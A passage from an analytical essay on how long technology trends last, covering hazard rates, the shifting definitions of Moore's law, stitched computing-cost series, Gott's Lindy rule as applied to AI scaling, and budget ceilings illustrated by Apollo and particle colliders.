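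We can do the same calculation for semiconductors. For DRAM prices, the number of breaks depends on whether we accept the weaker evidence for a break in 2001. For chip density, it depends on whether we count the single change in doubling time or all six flat spells. If we count the flat spells, density grew in only about 36 of the 54 years.

| What counts as a break | Breaks | Years at risk | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting ten more years |
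|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop of 20 years or more, eleven series | 8 | 564 | 1.4% | 87% |
| Any visible stop or slowdown, eleven series | 18 | 460 | 3.9% | 67% |
| Change of rate in DRAM prices, strong evidence only | 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 71% |
| Change of rate in DRAM prices, weaker evidence included | 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 50% |
| Change of rate in chip density | 1 | 54 | 1.9% | 83% |
| Flat spell in chip density | 6 | 36 | 17% | 16% |

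By comparison, if a jump worth a century of progress has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there is a 99% chance of a decade without one. Forecasters therefore have much more reason to worry about a change of rate than about such a jump. A change of rate can also speed progress up. Chip prices fell faster after 1995, although chip density grew more slowly after the early 1970s.

The hazard of 3.9% a year is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts presented its series as examples of trends that stopped. Several of the plateaus also coincide with the Second World War, which redirected research in many fields at once, so the 18 stops are not independent events. Even if they were, chance alone would leave a 95% range of about 2.3% to 6.2% a year. The rows with a single break are far less certain, because one break in 30 years is compatible with a hazard between 0.1%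 and 19% a year. The history of a single technology therefore can't supply a useful base rate.

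## How much of a long-lived law is a change of metric or technology?

A famous trend can owe much of its length to changes in what people measure and which devices they include. Gordon Moore's original trend, a yearly doubling of the number of components on a chip, lasted 16 years at most. Some later versions of "Moore's law" go back more than a century and still haven't ended, but they allow both the metric and the technology to change.

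### From the cheapest chip to the most complex

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts from a manufacturing trade-off. Putting more components on a chip spreads the chip's cost over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that are faulty. At any given time, there is therefore a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Moore estimated that this number was 50 in 1965 and expected it to double about every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

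Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In his *1995 SPIE Speech*, he explained that the first point was a single transistor. He used real chips to represent the minimum-cost ones because he assumed that the most complex chip of any year would not be much more complex than the one with the lowest cost per component.

The metric was already shifting in 1965. Tuomi reports in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that, on Moore's cost curves, the cost per component in 1962 was lowest at about 10 components per chip. That number rose to 50 by 1965, doubling every 15 or 16 months. The yearly doubling came instead from the chips that companies were making.

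Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth since 1959 into parts. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had made room for about 32 times as many components per unit of area, which together account for a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer designs that wasted less space, and he thought such designs could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the number of components every 21 months, which supports his forecast.

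By 1975, Moore was tracking the most complex chips, whatever their cost. Tuomi points out that the 1975 data point was a 16,384-bit memory chip, which Moore counted as about 64,000 components. Intel withdrew it within months. Intel's 8080 processor, from the same period, had 4,500 transistors. If Moore had ended with the 8080, the doubling time since 1959 would have been 16 months instead of 12.

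### The 18-month version

Moore denied ever giving 18 months as the doubling time. He said an Intel colleague got that figure by combining the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds (the number of steps a chip takes per second). Tuomi doubts this story, because people were already using the 18-month figure in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. Attributing the figure to Moore is a widespread error, which even Nordhaus (2007) makes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*.

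People also began applying the law to processor speed, the power of whole computers and the price of computing. These are different claims, and Tuomi found that none of them matched an 18-month doubling for long.

| What people counted | Doubling time (or halving time for prices) |
|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | 22 months in the first decade, then 33, then 54 |
| Instructions per second on Intel processors, 1970s and 1980s | a little over 3 years |
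| Price of desktop computers, adjusted for quality | 50 months in 1976–1989, 28 in the early 1990s, 24 in the late 1990s |

The last figure is especially uncertain, because another method of adjusting for quality gives 53 months for the late 1990s.

Tuomi concludes that Moore's law was never valid. That seems too harsh for the version that has transistor counts doubling every two years. Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling about every 25 months. He finds slower growth over shorter periods partly because he included cheap versions of each processor as well as the best ones.

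However, the transistor count returned to the two-year line partly because the product changed. In the 1990s Intel began putting more and more memory on its processor chips, and memory packs transistors much more densely than the rest of a processor. In 1998 one version of Intel's Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a few months later had 19 million because Intel had added memory to the chip.

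The choice of date also affects how well a chip fits the trend. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that it belongs in 1983 if we date chips by their shipments. A trend that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 11 in seven years, so someone who can choose the date can make a chip fit the trend much better.

Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" that companies can rely on, and argues that the law's actual performance does not justify such praise.

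### Process names and whole systems

Chip makers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length. The length once matched a real feature of the chip, but a "3-nanometre" process has no important dimension of 3 nanometres, and its neighbouring transistor gates are roughly 50 nanometres apart. If the names were real lengths, moving from a 5-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process would fit 2.8 times as many transistors into the same area. A forecaster who tracks the names could see steady progress even if transistors stopped shrinking.

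Newer laws apply to other devices. "Huang's law" is the claim that the performance of graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, doubles about every 13 months. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, compared it with the cost of a given amount of GPU computation, which halved every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022.

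A whole system can also get faster by using more processors, even if each processor stays the same. According to Nordhaus, the speed of the leading supercomputer rose 4,700-fold between June 1993 and November 2006, doubling about every 13 months, but the 2006 machine had 131,072 processors.

### Joining adding machines to microchips

Nordhaus built one of the best-known stitched series, a long record made by joining the records of successive technologies. It covers 253 devices and seven stages of computing: calculation by hand, mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors.

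The metric changes along with the devices. For machines up to about 1944, Nordhaus mainly used the time they took to add numbers. For later machines he used instructions per second and formulas that also include features such as memory, and for modern ones he used benchmarks, which are sets of standard programs. One of these benchmarks includes playing chess and simulating particle physics, so it could not be run on an adding machine.

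To check whether the joins had distorted the series, Nordhaus timed a personal computer on simple arithmetic. It did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By this test the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with 410 billion times by the stitched index. This is good evidence that the joins introduced little error for arithmetic, but it doesn't show how well the index represents everything else computers do. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) notes that Nordhaus's approach leaves out storage and the movement of data in and out of the machine.

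The choice of metric can matter a great deal over long periods. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* finds that since the 1940s, the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every 5 years. For floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with decimal points, tenfold growth has taken 7.7 years. Over 70 years, the faster rate produces about 80,000 times as much growth as the slower one.

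In Nordhaus's series, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, an average halving time of 3.6 years. But that average doesn't describe any period well. The cost hardly fell until 1945, then halved at least once every 3.2 years. In the decade from 1985, it halved every 11 months.

Even the slow start is uncertain. Moravec (1998) writes in *ROBOT* that calculators became a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940, whereas Nordhaus estimates that the best machines before the war were 10 to 100 times faster. Nordhaus collected performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12.

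### Faster than exponential, or a trend with a break

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a similar chart that runs from electromechanical machines to chips, and he argues that the growth rate itself keeps rising. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that it took ninety years to get the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that the world now added that much every day. This is weak evidence of a rising growth rate, because exponential growth at a constant rate produces the same pattern. If a quantity reaches 1 in 1990 and doubles every year, it reaches 1,024 in 2000 and is then growing by about two units a day.

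Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the idea properly. They used six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only the points that set a new record. The researchers fitted a curve whose doubling time can change steadily:

doubling time = D + 0.693·λ·t

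Here D is the doubling time at the start, t is the number of years since then, and λ is a parameter estimated from the data. If λ is zero, the doubling time is constant and the trend is exponential. In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so the doubling times were getting shorter.

This curve can't continue indefinitely. If λ is −0.1, for example, a doubling time of 5 years falls to zero in 72 years, at which point performance would be infinite. The researchers' estimates of when this would happen were too uncertain to be useful.

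Nagy and colleagues also tried fitting two exponentials with a single change of rate between them. After a penalty for the extra parameters, this model scored slightly better than the smooth curve in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to show which is right. The apparent acceleration could therefore come from one break, like the one Nordhaus dates to about 1944. Nagy and colleagues expect the two-exponential model to forecast badly, because a model that allows one change of rate gives no reason to rule out another.

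Either way, a single exponential does not fit the data, so the century of progress in computing is not an example of a century-long exponential trend. Farmer and Lafond suggest, based on these studies, that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

*Discovering a Regularity* (2019) presents an even longer law, an "800-year law" of progress in small arms, and selects whichever candidate model fits best. Nagy and colleagues warn that it is dangerous to choose a curve only because it fits well.

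### An airspeed record with several engines

The airspeed record stopped rising in 1976. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the earlier rise as the work of three or four generations of technology, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Engineers improved each type until it approached its limits, and then a better type replaced it.

Someone who studied only propeller aircraft would have seen a trend end around the Second World War. By 1970, engineers had replaced one engine type after another, so someone who studied the whole record might have expected them to do so again, but that forecast would have failed within a decade.

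When the trend ended also depends on which aircraft qualify. In 1967 the rocket-powered X-15 flew at more than 7,000 km/h, about twice the speed at which the record stopped rising. It does not count towards this record because a bomber had to carry it into the air.

### One trend, four lifetimes

To show how much these choices matter, we apply four rules to the cost of computing. Under each rule, the trend continues as long as computing speed, or the amount of computing a dollar buys, doubles at least once every five years. The 2000–2022 figures come from Coyle and Hampton, the earlier costs from Nordhaus, and the speed of early calculators from Moravec. CPUs are computers' general-purpose processors.

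| What stays fixed | What we count | Period | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric and device | Cost of running standard benchmarks on CPUs | 2000–2015 | 15 years |
| Metric only | The same cost, switching from CPUs to GPUs | 2000–2022, not ended | more than 22 years |
| Purpose only | Cost of computation, with different tests for different periods | 1944–2022, not ended | more than 78 years |
| Nothing, as long as some measure doubles | Speed of calculators until 1940, then cost of computation | 1900–2022, not ended | more than 122 years |

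The first lifetime is too short because it begins where the data begin. Nordhaus's series has microprocessors going back to 1971, and if we include them and allow the benchmarks to change, the CPU trend lasts 44 years.

The trend's end is clearer, though it also depends on the threshold. On average across four benchmark scores, the cost of CPU computation halved every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015 and only about every 21 years after that. But the scores differed widely after 2015. On the one that improved fastest, the cost still halved every 5.9 years, so the trend would have continued under a threshold of six years per halving. On another, the cost rose by 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the chip shortages of the pandemic may have contributed to the rise.

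The second lifetime depends on how much weight the GPUs get. Coyle and Hampton had no data on GPU use, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs make up 5% of the mix by 2022, the combined cost halves only every 16 years after 2015, and the trend has ended. If they make up 50%, it halves every 3.6 years. With weights based on the world's top supercomputers, it halves every 5.1 years, and the trend narrowly fails our test.

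The 3.6-year figure is slightly shorter than the 3.7 years for GPUs alone. This can happen because shifting weight in the average from a more expensive chip to a cheaper one lowers the average cost beyond any fall in each chip's cost.

### Should a successor count?

The main argument for stitching successive technologies into one trend is that users care about what a technology does for them. A weather forecaster who needs a trillion calculations doesn't mind whether vacuum tubes or transistors do them. Successors have also arrived repeatedly, six times across Nordhaus's seven stages, and in the later successions the new technology was in use before the old one disappeared. Anyone who had treated the limits of vacuum tubes as the limits of computing would have been badly wrong.

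In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), on steve.blog, the investor Steve Jurvetson argued that each technology follows an S-curve while the long-term trend continues, and that even the Great Depression and the world wars did not noticeably change that trend. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument for measuring whole technological domains.

One problem is that people usually choose which pieces to join into one curve after they know what happened. GPUs look like the natural successor to CPUs because they became cheap and useful for AI. Jurvetson himself warned, in a comment that Nagy and colleagues quote, that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". He was talking about dividing a curve, but his warning also applies to joining pieces together.

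Researchers also tend to miss failed successions. Suppose that 80 technologies each improve for 20 years and then reach a limit, and that a successor continues the trend half the time. After 20 years 40 trends continue, after 40 years 20 do, and after 60 years 10 do. A researcher who collects only the trends that lasted more than 60 years will find 10, which together contain 30 successful successions and no failures. Over the same 60 years, the full set of 80 trends had 70 successes and 70 failures. The airspeed record is unusual because it was famous enough for people to keep citing it after it stopped improving.

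We therefore think a stitched series can show that successions are possible, but is poor evidence of how likely the next one is.

### A test to fix in advance

Researchers could remove most of this freedom by agreeing on a few rules before they see the later data:

1. Define the task, the unit and the minimum quality. An example is the cost in constant dollars of multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) to a given accuracy.
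2. Accept a successor only if people can buy it and it performs the same task. Measure the old and new devices on that task for at least three years before joining their records.
3. Set a minimum rate of improvement, such as half the average rate over the first ten years.
4. Set a deadline. If no device brings the rate back above the minimum within five years, the trend ended when the rate first fell below it.

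Researchers would then need a list of tasks that doesn't depend on what happened next, such as every task with published cost or performance figures in 1980. The results would include every task, even those for which no successor appeared. The numbers in these rules are somewhat arbitrary, but fixing them early stops anyone from adjusting them later to save a favourite trend.

If someone had set such rules for the airspeed record in 1970, limiting it to crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, the trend would have ended in 1976. There would be no dispute over the X-15 or future engines.

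In computing, whether a GPU counts as a successor to the CPU would depend on the task. GPUs can multiply matrices, so for that task the trend could continue through the switch. But they are of little help with programs in which each step needs the result of the previous one, so for those programs the trend would have to continue on CPUs, where progress slowed sharply.

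## Does a trend's age tell us how long it has left?

A trend's age is useful evidence of how long it has left when a forecaster knows almost nothing else about it, and much less useful otherwise. According to a popular rule, something that has lasted a number of years has an even chance of lasting that many more. In May 2026 Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* and calculated a 22% chance that the current trend would end within two years. His figure depends heavily on when the trend began, and people can disagree about that by decades, as the history of Moore's law shows.

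### From the Berlin Wall to AI

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, explains that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations and assumed only that he had arrived at a random moment in the Wall's life. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of it. The Wall would have 24 years left if he was at the start of that half, with a quarter of its life over, and two years and eight months left if he was at the end, with three quarters over. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall's remaining life would be between those two figures. The Wall fell 20 years later.

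Gott published the argument in 1993 with a 95% range, which runs from 1/39 of a thing's present age to 39 times its present age. Both ranges come from one formula:

chance that the remaining life is at least Y times the present age = 1/(1 + Y)

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot had described a similar rule in 1982. He called it Lindy's law, after a story about the careers of comedians. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) distinguishes a broad version, in which older things tend to have longer futures, from narrow versions, in which a thing's expected remaining lifetime equals its current age.

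Alexander argues that a narrow version should be our default "in conditions of true ignorance". He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, but if it erupted ten minutes ago, one is quite likely. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott credits a similar example to Monton and Kierland, who defended his argument.

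Alexander doesn't think AI is a complete mystery. He notes that forecasters who model its inputs, such as data centres, expect companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. He offers the rule to readers who don't trust those forecasters.

### Where the 22% comes from

Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI models from 2019, so he takes the trend to be seven years old. He also assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving to a given age falls as a power of that age. If the power is α, a trend of age a survives another s years with probability (a/(a + s))^α, and so:

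chance of ending within s years = 1 − (a/(a + s))^α

Gott's rule is the case in which α is 1. Under this rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within the next two years.

The trend's chance of surviving another s years, a/(a + s), is one half when s equals a, so its median remaining life is seven years. Its mean remaining life is infinite, so Alexander is describing the median when he writes that we might expect the trend to continue "on average" for another seven years. To calculate the mean, we add up the chance that the trend is still going in each future year. The total is about 19 years if we count the next 100 years, 35 if we count the next 1,000 and 83 if we count the next million, and it grows without limit.

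The mean remaining life is seven years only if α is 2. The chance of an end within two years would then be 40%, and the median remaining life only 2.9 years. A forecaster who took "on average" literally would calculate nearly twice Alexander's risk.

The 22% covers speed-ups as well as slowdowns, because Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend "changes shape". If half of such changes are speed-ups, the chance that the next change is a slowdown and comes within two years is about 11%.

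### When did the trend begin?

The rule uses only the trend's age, so any error in the starting date directly changes the estimate of how long the trend has left. The table shows four possible starting dates for AI.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, when AI capabilities may have started growing faster | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |
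| 2019, the start of the scaling era | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| 2012, the start of the boom in deep learning | 14 years | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 1944, if AI continues the long fall in the cost of computing | 82 years | 82 years | 2.4% |

Alexander says a trend's age should be counted from its last change, which favours a late starting date. The speed-up that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024 fell just short of their threshold for a break, so a forecaster who accepts that threshold can keep 2019 as the starting date. A slightly lower threshold would move the start to 2024 and raise the risk from 22% to 50%.

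It seems wasteful to ignore everything before the last change. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give a formula that uses the earlier record too. If a trend changed n times in an observation period of T years, then:

chance of another change within s years = 1 − (T/(T + s))^(n + 1)

The chance of another change within two years is 23% if there has been one change since 2012, and 40% if there has been one since 2019. The formula reduces the effect of the most recent change, but the forecaster still has to decide when to start counting.

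The airspeed record shows how much the choice of start date can matter. In 1970, someone who dated the trend from 1903 would have calculated an 8% chance that it would end by 1976, which it did. Someone who dated it from 1956, when the record began to rise much faster, would have calculated 30%. The later date gave the better forecast, but a single case is weak evidence.

### Falling, constant and rising hazards

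Under Gott's rule, the hazard is one divided by the trend's age, so it falls from about 14% a year at seven years to 7% at fourteen. The hazard could instead stay constant, or rise as the trend approaches some limit. To compare these three cases, we set each hazard so that a seven-year-old trend has a median remaining life of seven years.

| Hazard | Ends within 2 years, at age 7 | Lasts 30 more years, at age 7 | Ends within 2 years, at age 14 | Median remaining life at age 14 |
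|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (Gott's rule) | 22% | 19% | 12.5% | 14 years |
| Constant | 18% | 5% | 18% | 7 years |
| Rising in proportion to age | 14% | 0.2% | 25% | 4.5 years |

The three hazards give fairly similar two-year forecasts for a young trend, but very different long-range ones. If AI's trend survives until 2033, its median remaining life would have doubled under Gott's rule but shrunk by a third under the rising hazard.

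If we know that a trend has the same chance of ending each year, and we know what that chance is, we learn nothing from its age about how long it has left. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of an excited atom that decays at a known rate. Learning that the atom has already lasted 15 minutes doesn't change how much longer we should expect it to last.

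However, we rarely know a technology trend's hazard, and Ord shows that this uncertainty alone can produce a Lindy effect. Suppose that half of all trends have a hazard of 2% a year and the other half 20%. Among new trends, the average hazard is 11%. After ten years, most of the trends with a 20% hazard have ended, and the average among the survivors is 4%. After twenty years it is 2.3%. Each trend's hazard stays the same, but the average falls because older trends are more likely to be ones with a 2% hazard.

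Ord then assumes the hazard is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. This makes the chance of survival follow a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1, as in Gott's rule. The same method gives a Pareto distribution for some hazards that rise with age. If the hazard is proportional to age but we don't know how steeply it rises, α is 2. Ord also describes a model by the writer Nassim Taleb in which a thing's health drifts up and down at random, and the thing ends when its health falls below a minimum.

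| What we assume about the hazard | α | Chance that a 7-year-old trend ends within 2 years | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on health that drifts at random | 1/2 | 12% | 21 years |
| It is constant, but we don't know its size | 1 | 22% | 7 years |
| It rises in proportion to age, but we don't know how steeply | 2 | 40% | 2.9 years |

As the last row shows, our estimate of a trend's remaining life can grow with its age even if every trend wears out, though the estimate is shorter than the rule implies. This partly answers the objection that the rule only suits things that don't wear out. *Lindy's Law* (Eliazar, 2017) describes things that follow the rule as "anti-ageing", since their expected remaining life grows as they get older.

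Ord finds that the effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, roughly as it does for people in old age. The effect also fades over time if we know that the hazard can't be below some minimum.

### Why Gott's tests are weak evidence

Gott tested his 95% range on the 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all of them within the range. Gott also tested it on the 313 world leaders then in office. By his 2007 count, the range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

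These results are less impressive than they seem, partly because the top of the range is 1,521 times the bottom. For a seven-year-old trend, it runs from about nine weeks to 273 years. More seriously, a range like this will be right about 95% of the time for almost any group of things observed at random moments, even things that age. Gott calculated that it would be right for 96% of the people alive in 1993. But Caves points out that the same rule gives a 50-year-old woman a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

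Ord explains this by distinguishing calibration from accuracy. If we predict every year that a person will live for as many more years as they have already lived, half of our predictions over that person's life will be too low and half too high. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they are far too low for children and far too high for the old. An ordinary life table is also calibrated, and its errors are much smaller.

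Caves proposed a stricter test. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his university department and chose the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would die sooner, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves reports that all six had died and that he would have won every bet.

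Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. Caves agrees that it works for a dog picked without regard to age, but says it is useless for prediction because a forecaster who uses the rule has to know the age. We think Caves is right. AI forecasters ask about one trend whose approximate age they know, and a high success rate across trends of mixed ages doesn't tell them how accurate the rule is for trends of that age.

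People may not be asking how long AI's trend will last at a random time either. They ask because the trend has recently become fast and important. Gott warns against using his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin. The rule will underestimate how long trends have left if they attract this attention early, and overestimate it if they attract it mostly near a peak, as in a financial bubble.

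Nobody appears to have tested the rule on historical trends in technology performance. The closest test may be *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, an essay that uses hypothetical yearly predictions of how much longer the wheeled huts once used for sea bathing would last. It covers only one product, and it tests how long that product survived rather than how long its performance kept improving. A proper test would take many trends at a fixed date and check whether the older ones were less likely to end over the next decade. This would be difficult with existing databases because they rarely show when a trend began.

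### When known limits should override the rule

Caves shows that the rule follows from a particular prior belief about lifetimes, in which no length of time is more natural than any other. He still calls the rule "your best bet" when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale. Gott replies that he assumes only that he doesn't know the time scale, not that there isn't one.

They agree more than their argument suggests, because Gott also says that better information can give a better forecast. His example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the 1993 paper appeared. Gott's rule gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Taking account of earlier presidents' terms narrowed this to 72 to 4,295 days. Adding election dates, the two-term limit and the risks of death or removal narrowed it further, to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office after another 2,795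 days, so all three ranges were correct, but the last would have been by far the most useful.

A trend that uses up a finite resource can last only until it reaches the limit of that resource. Suppose that AI training uses 1% of the most electricity that the world could supply to it, and that its use doubles every year. It will reach the limit in 6.6 years, whether the trend is five years old or fifty. If the hazard rises in proportion to the share of the resource in use, it rises exponentially, and the Lindy effect disappears. A finite budget would have the same result.

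Gordon Moore's 1975 forecast shows how knowing about a limit can improve on Gott's rule. The number of components per chip had by then doubled yearly for 16 years, so the rule would have given a 24% chance that the trend would change by 1980. Moore correctly predicted a slowdown because he had worked out how little clever design could still contribute.

Experts can also be wrong about limits, as energy modelers were about the lowest possible cost of solar power. A supposed limit should therefore count for more if someone has measured how much of the resource remains, as Moore did, than if it only reflects a feeling that progress can't go on like this.

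### Alexander's challenge to the critics

Alexander's essay recounts a failed attempt to fit an S-curve to AI progress and puts the burden of proof on people who say AI will never reach some worrying level. If they claim to understand the trend, he asks for their model, including how it accounts for the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. If they treat AI as a black box, he asks why they don't start from Lindy's law.

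It is fair to ask for a model from someone who says only that every exponential ends. But the default gives a seven-year-old trend a 59% chance of ending within ten years and only a 26% chance of lasting another twenty, so anyone who is confident that AI's trend will last until the 2040s also needs a model.

Critics also have a third option, which is to use the record of other trends. The statistical paper *The Median Residual Lifetime*, which uses the length of strikes as an example, studies a more flexible Pareto distribution in which the median remaining life rises in a straight line with age but doesn't have to start at zero. If b is the median life of a brand-new trend and α is 1, the formula becomes:

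chance of ending within s years = s/(b + a + s)

Prior knowledge then has the same effect as adding b years to the trend's age. The stops in AI Impacts' eleven series imply a median life of about 18 years, if a trend is equally likely to stop in any year of its life. With b set to 18, the chance that AI's trend stops or visibly slows within two years is 9% if it began in 2024, 7% if it began in 2019 and 6% if it began in 2012. The starting date matters much less than under Gott's rule, which gave 50%, 22% and 12.5% for the same three dates. However, the forecast now depends on whether AI resembles the technologies in those eleven series.

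## Do trends driven by spending end sooner than trends driven by efficiency?

Trends driven by spending end sooner if the spending grows much faster than the economy, because no budget can outgrow the economy for long. The only other evidence is a handful of historical cases, which suggest that it also matters whether sales of a technology fund its improvement. Sales of solar panels and computer chips did so for decades, whereas Moon landings and particle accelerators depended on governments that eventually stopped increasing their funding.

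### Money and value for money

The amount of anything people buy, such as computing power, equals the money they spend times the amount each unit of money buys. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in quantity = growth in spending × growth in what a unit of money buys

If a budget doubles and each dollar buys 50% more, the quantity bought triples. We call a trend spending-driven if larger budgets account for most of its growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and efficiency-driven if better value for money does.

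The Santa Fe and MIT collections cover only efficiency, so base rates from them can't tell us how long a budget will keep growing.

### The time until spending reaches a ceiling

Suppose that spending is now a share s of the economy, and that the most anyone will pay is a share c. Each year spending grows by a factor g and the economy by a factor y. After T years, spending is a share s·(g/y)^T of the economy. Setting this equal to c and taking logarithms gives the time until spending reaches the ceiling:

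T = log(c/s) / log(g/y)

If spending grows no faster than the economy, it never reaches the ceiling.

In a hypothetical industry, computing power grows fourfold a year because spending triples and each dollar buys a third more. The economy grows 2% a year, and spending can rise at most a hundredfold relative to it, so the trend lasts log(100)/log(3/1.02), or 4.3 years. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, so computing power grows 1.36-fold a year (1.33 × 1.02). Its doubling time rises from six months to 27 months.

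The table shows how long spending could keep growing at other rates and with other ceilings, if the economy still grows 2% a year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Room for a tenfold rise | Room for a hundredfold rise | Room for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| 1.1-fold | 30 years | 61 years | 91 years |

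If spending triples every year, a tenfold difference in the spending ceiling changes when the trend ends by only about two years. The growth rate matters much more. A trend driven by a budget that grows 10% a year could last several decades.

These figures assume that spending grows at full speed until it reaches the ceiling. In practice, investors or governments may hesitate earlier, and spending can also fall.

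### Apollo

NASA's annual budget grew about 1.6-fold a year between 1960 and 1965, from $500 million to $5.2 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total cost of the Moon programme at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. That peak was about 0.4% of American GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, peaked at the same share, and funding for both programmes fell quickly afterwards. Even if Congress had been willing to spend all of GDP on Apollo, the budget could have kept growing 1.6-fold a year for less than 15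 more years.

People last landed on the Moon in 1972. The record for the greatest altitude people have reached dates from 1970 and, according to AI Impacts, still stood in 2023.

Apollo isn't a clean test of the ceiling formula, because the programme had also achieved its goal. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA said that the planned objectives were complete and asked for no more money for the programme. But Apollo shows the risk of relying on a single buyer, who may lose interest.

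### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are a more surprising case, because most of their progress came from efficiency. Tigner (1981), in *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, reported that the beam energy available to physicists had risen about ten-million-fold in 50 years, while the cost per unit of energy had fallen about a million-fold, so the cost of a leading machine must have risen about tenfold. Energy therefore grew by 38% per year, spending by about 5% and energy per dollar by about 32%. Spending played a larger role in an earlier estimate by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, in which energy rose more than 100,000-fold and the cost of machines varied by a factor of 10 to 100.

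Tigner still warned that physicists were approaching a "cost barrier". He calculated that new machines would take a growing share of the field's money even if the cost per unit of energy kept falling at the old rate.

*High energy particle colliders* (Shiltsev, 2012) describes how the collision energy of the leading machines rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s and then slowed drastically. Russia abandoned one large collider in 1991. In 1993 the United States cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have reached 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV) at an estimated cost of $11.8 billion. The record passed from the Tevatron, which began colliding beams at about 2 TeV in 1985, to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008 with a design energy of 14 TeV. At the old pace, that sevenfold rise would have taken about eight years instead of 23.

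Efficiency was still improving. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) reports that the construction cost per billion electronvolts of collision energy fell from 60 million Swiss francs for a machine that opened in 1959 to 0.3 million for the LHC. That is about 10% a year, roughly as fast as the cost of solar modules has fallen over the long run. But for energy to keep rising tenfold per decade, or 26% a year, spending on each new machine would have had to grow by about 13% a year, more than tripling every decade.

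Research budgets did not grow like that. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, estimated that the world spent about $3 billion a year on particle physics. If a new collider could take a third of that for a decade, the most it could cost was about $10 billion. He then fitted a formula to the costs of 17 large machines, some built and some only planned. For a collider with superconducting magnets, it is:

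cost in billions of dollars = 2√(L/10) + 2√E + 2√(P/100)

L is the length of the tunnels in kilometres, E is the collision energy in TeV and P is the electric power in megawatts. A 100 TeV collider with 100 kilometres of tunnel and 400 megawatts of power would cost $30 billion, give or take 30%. That is three times what Shiltsev thought the world could afford.

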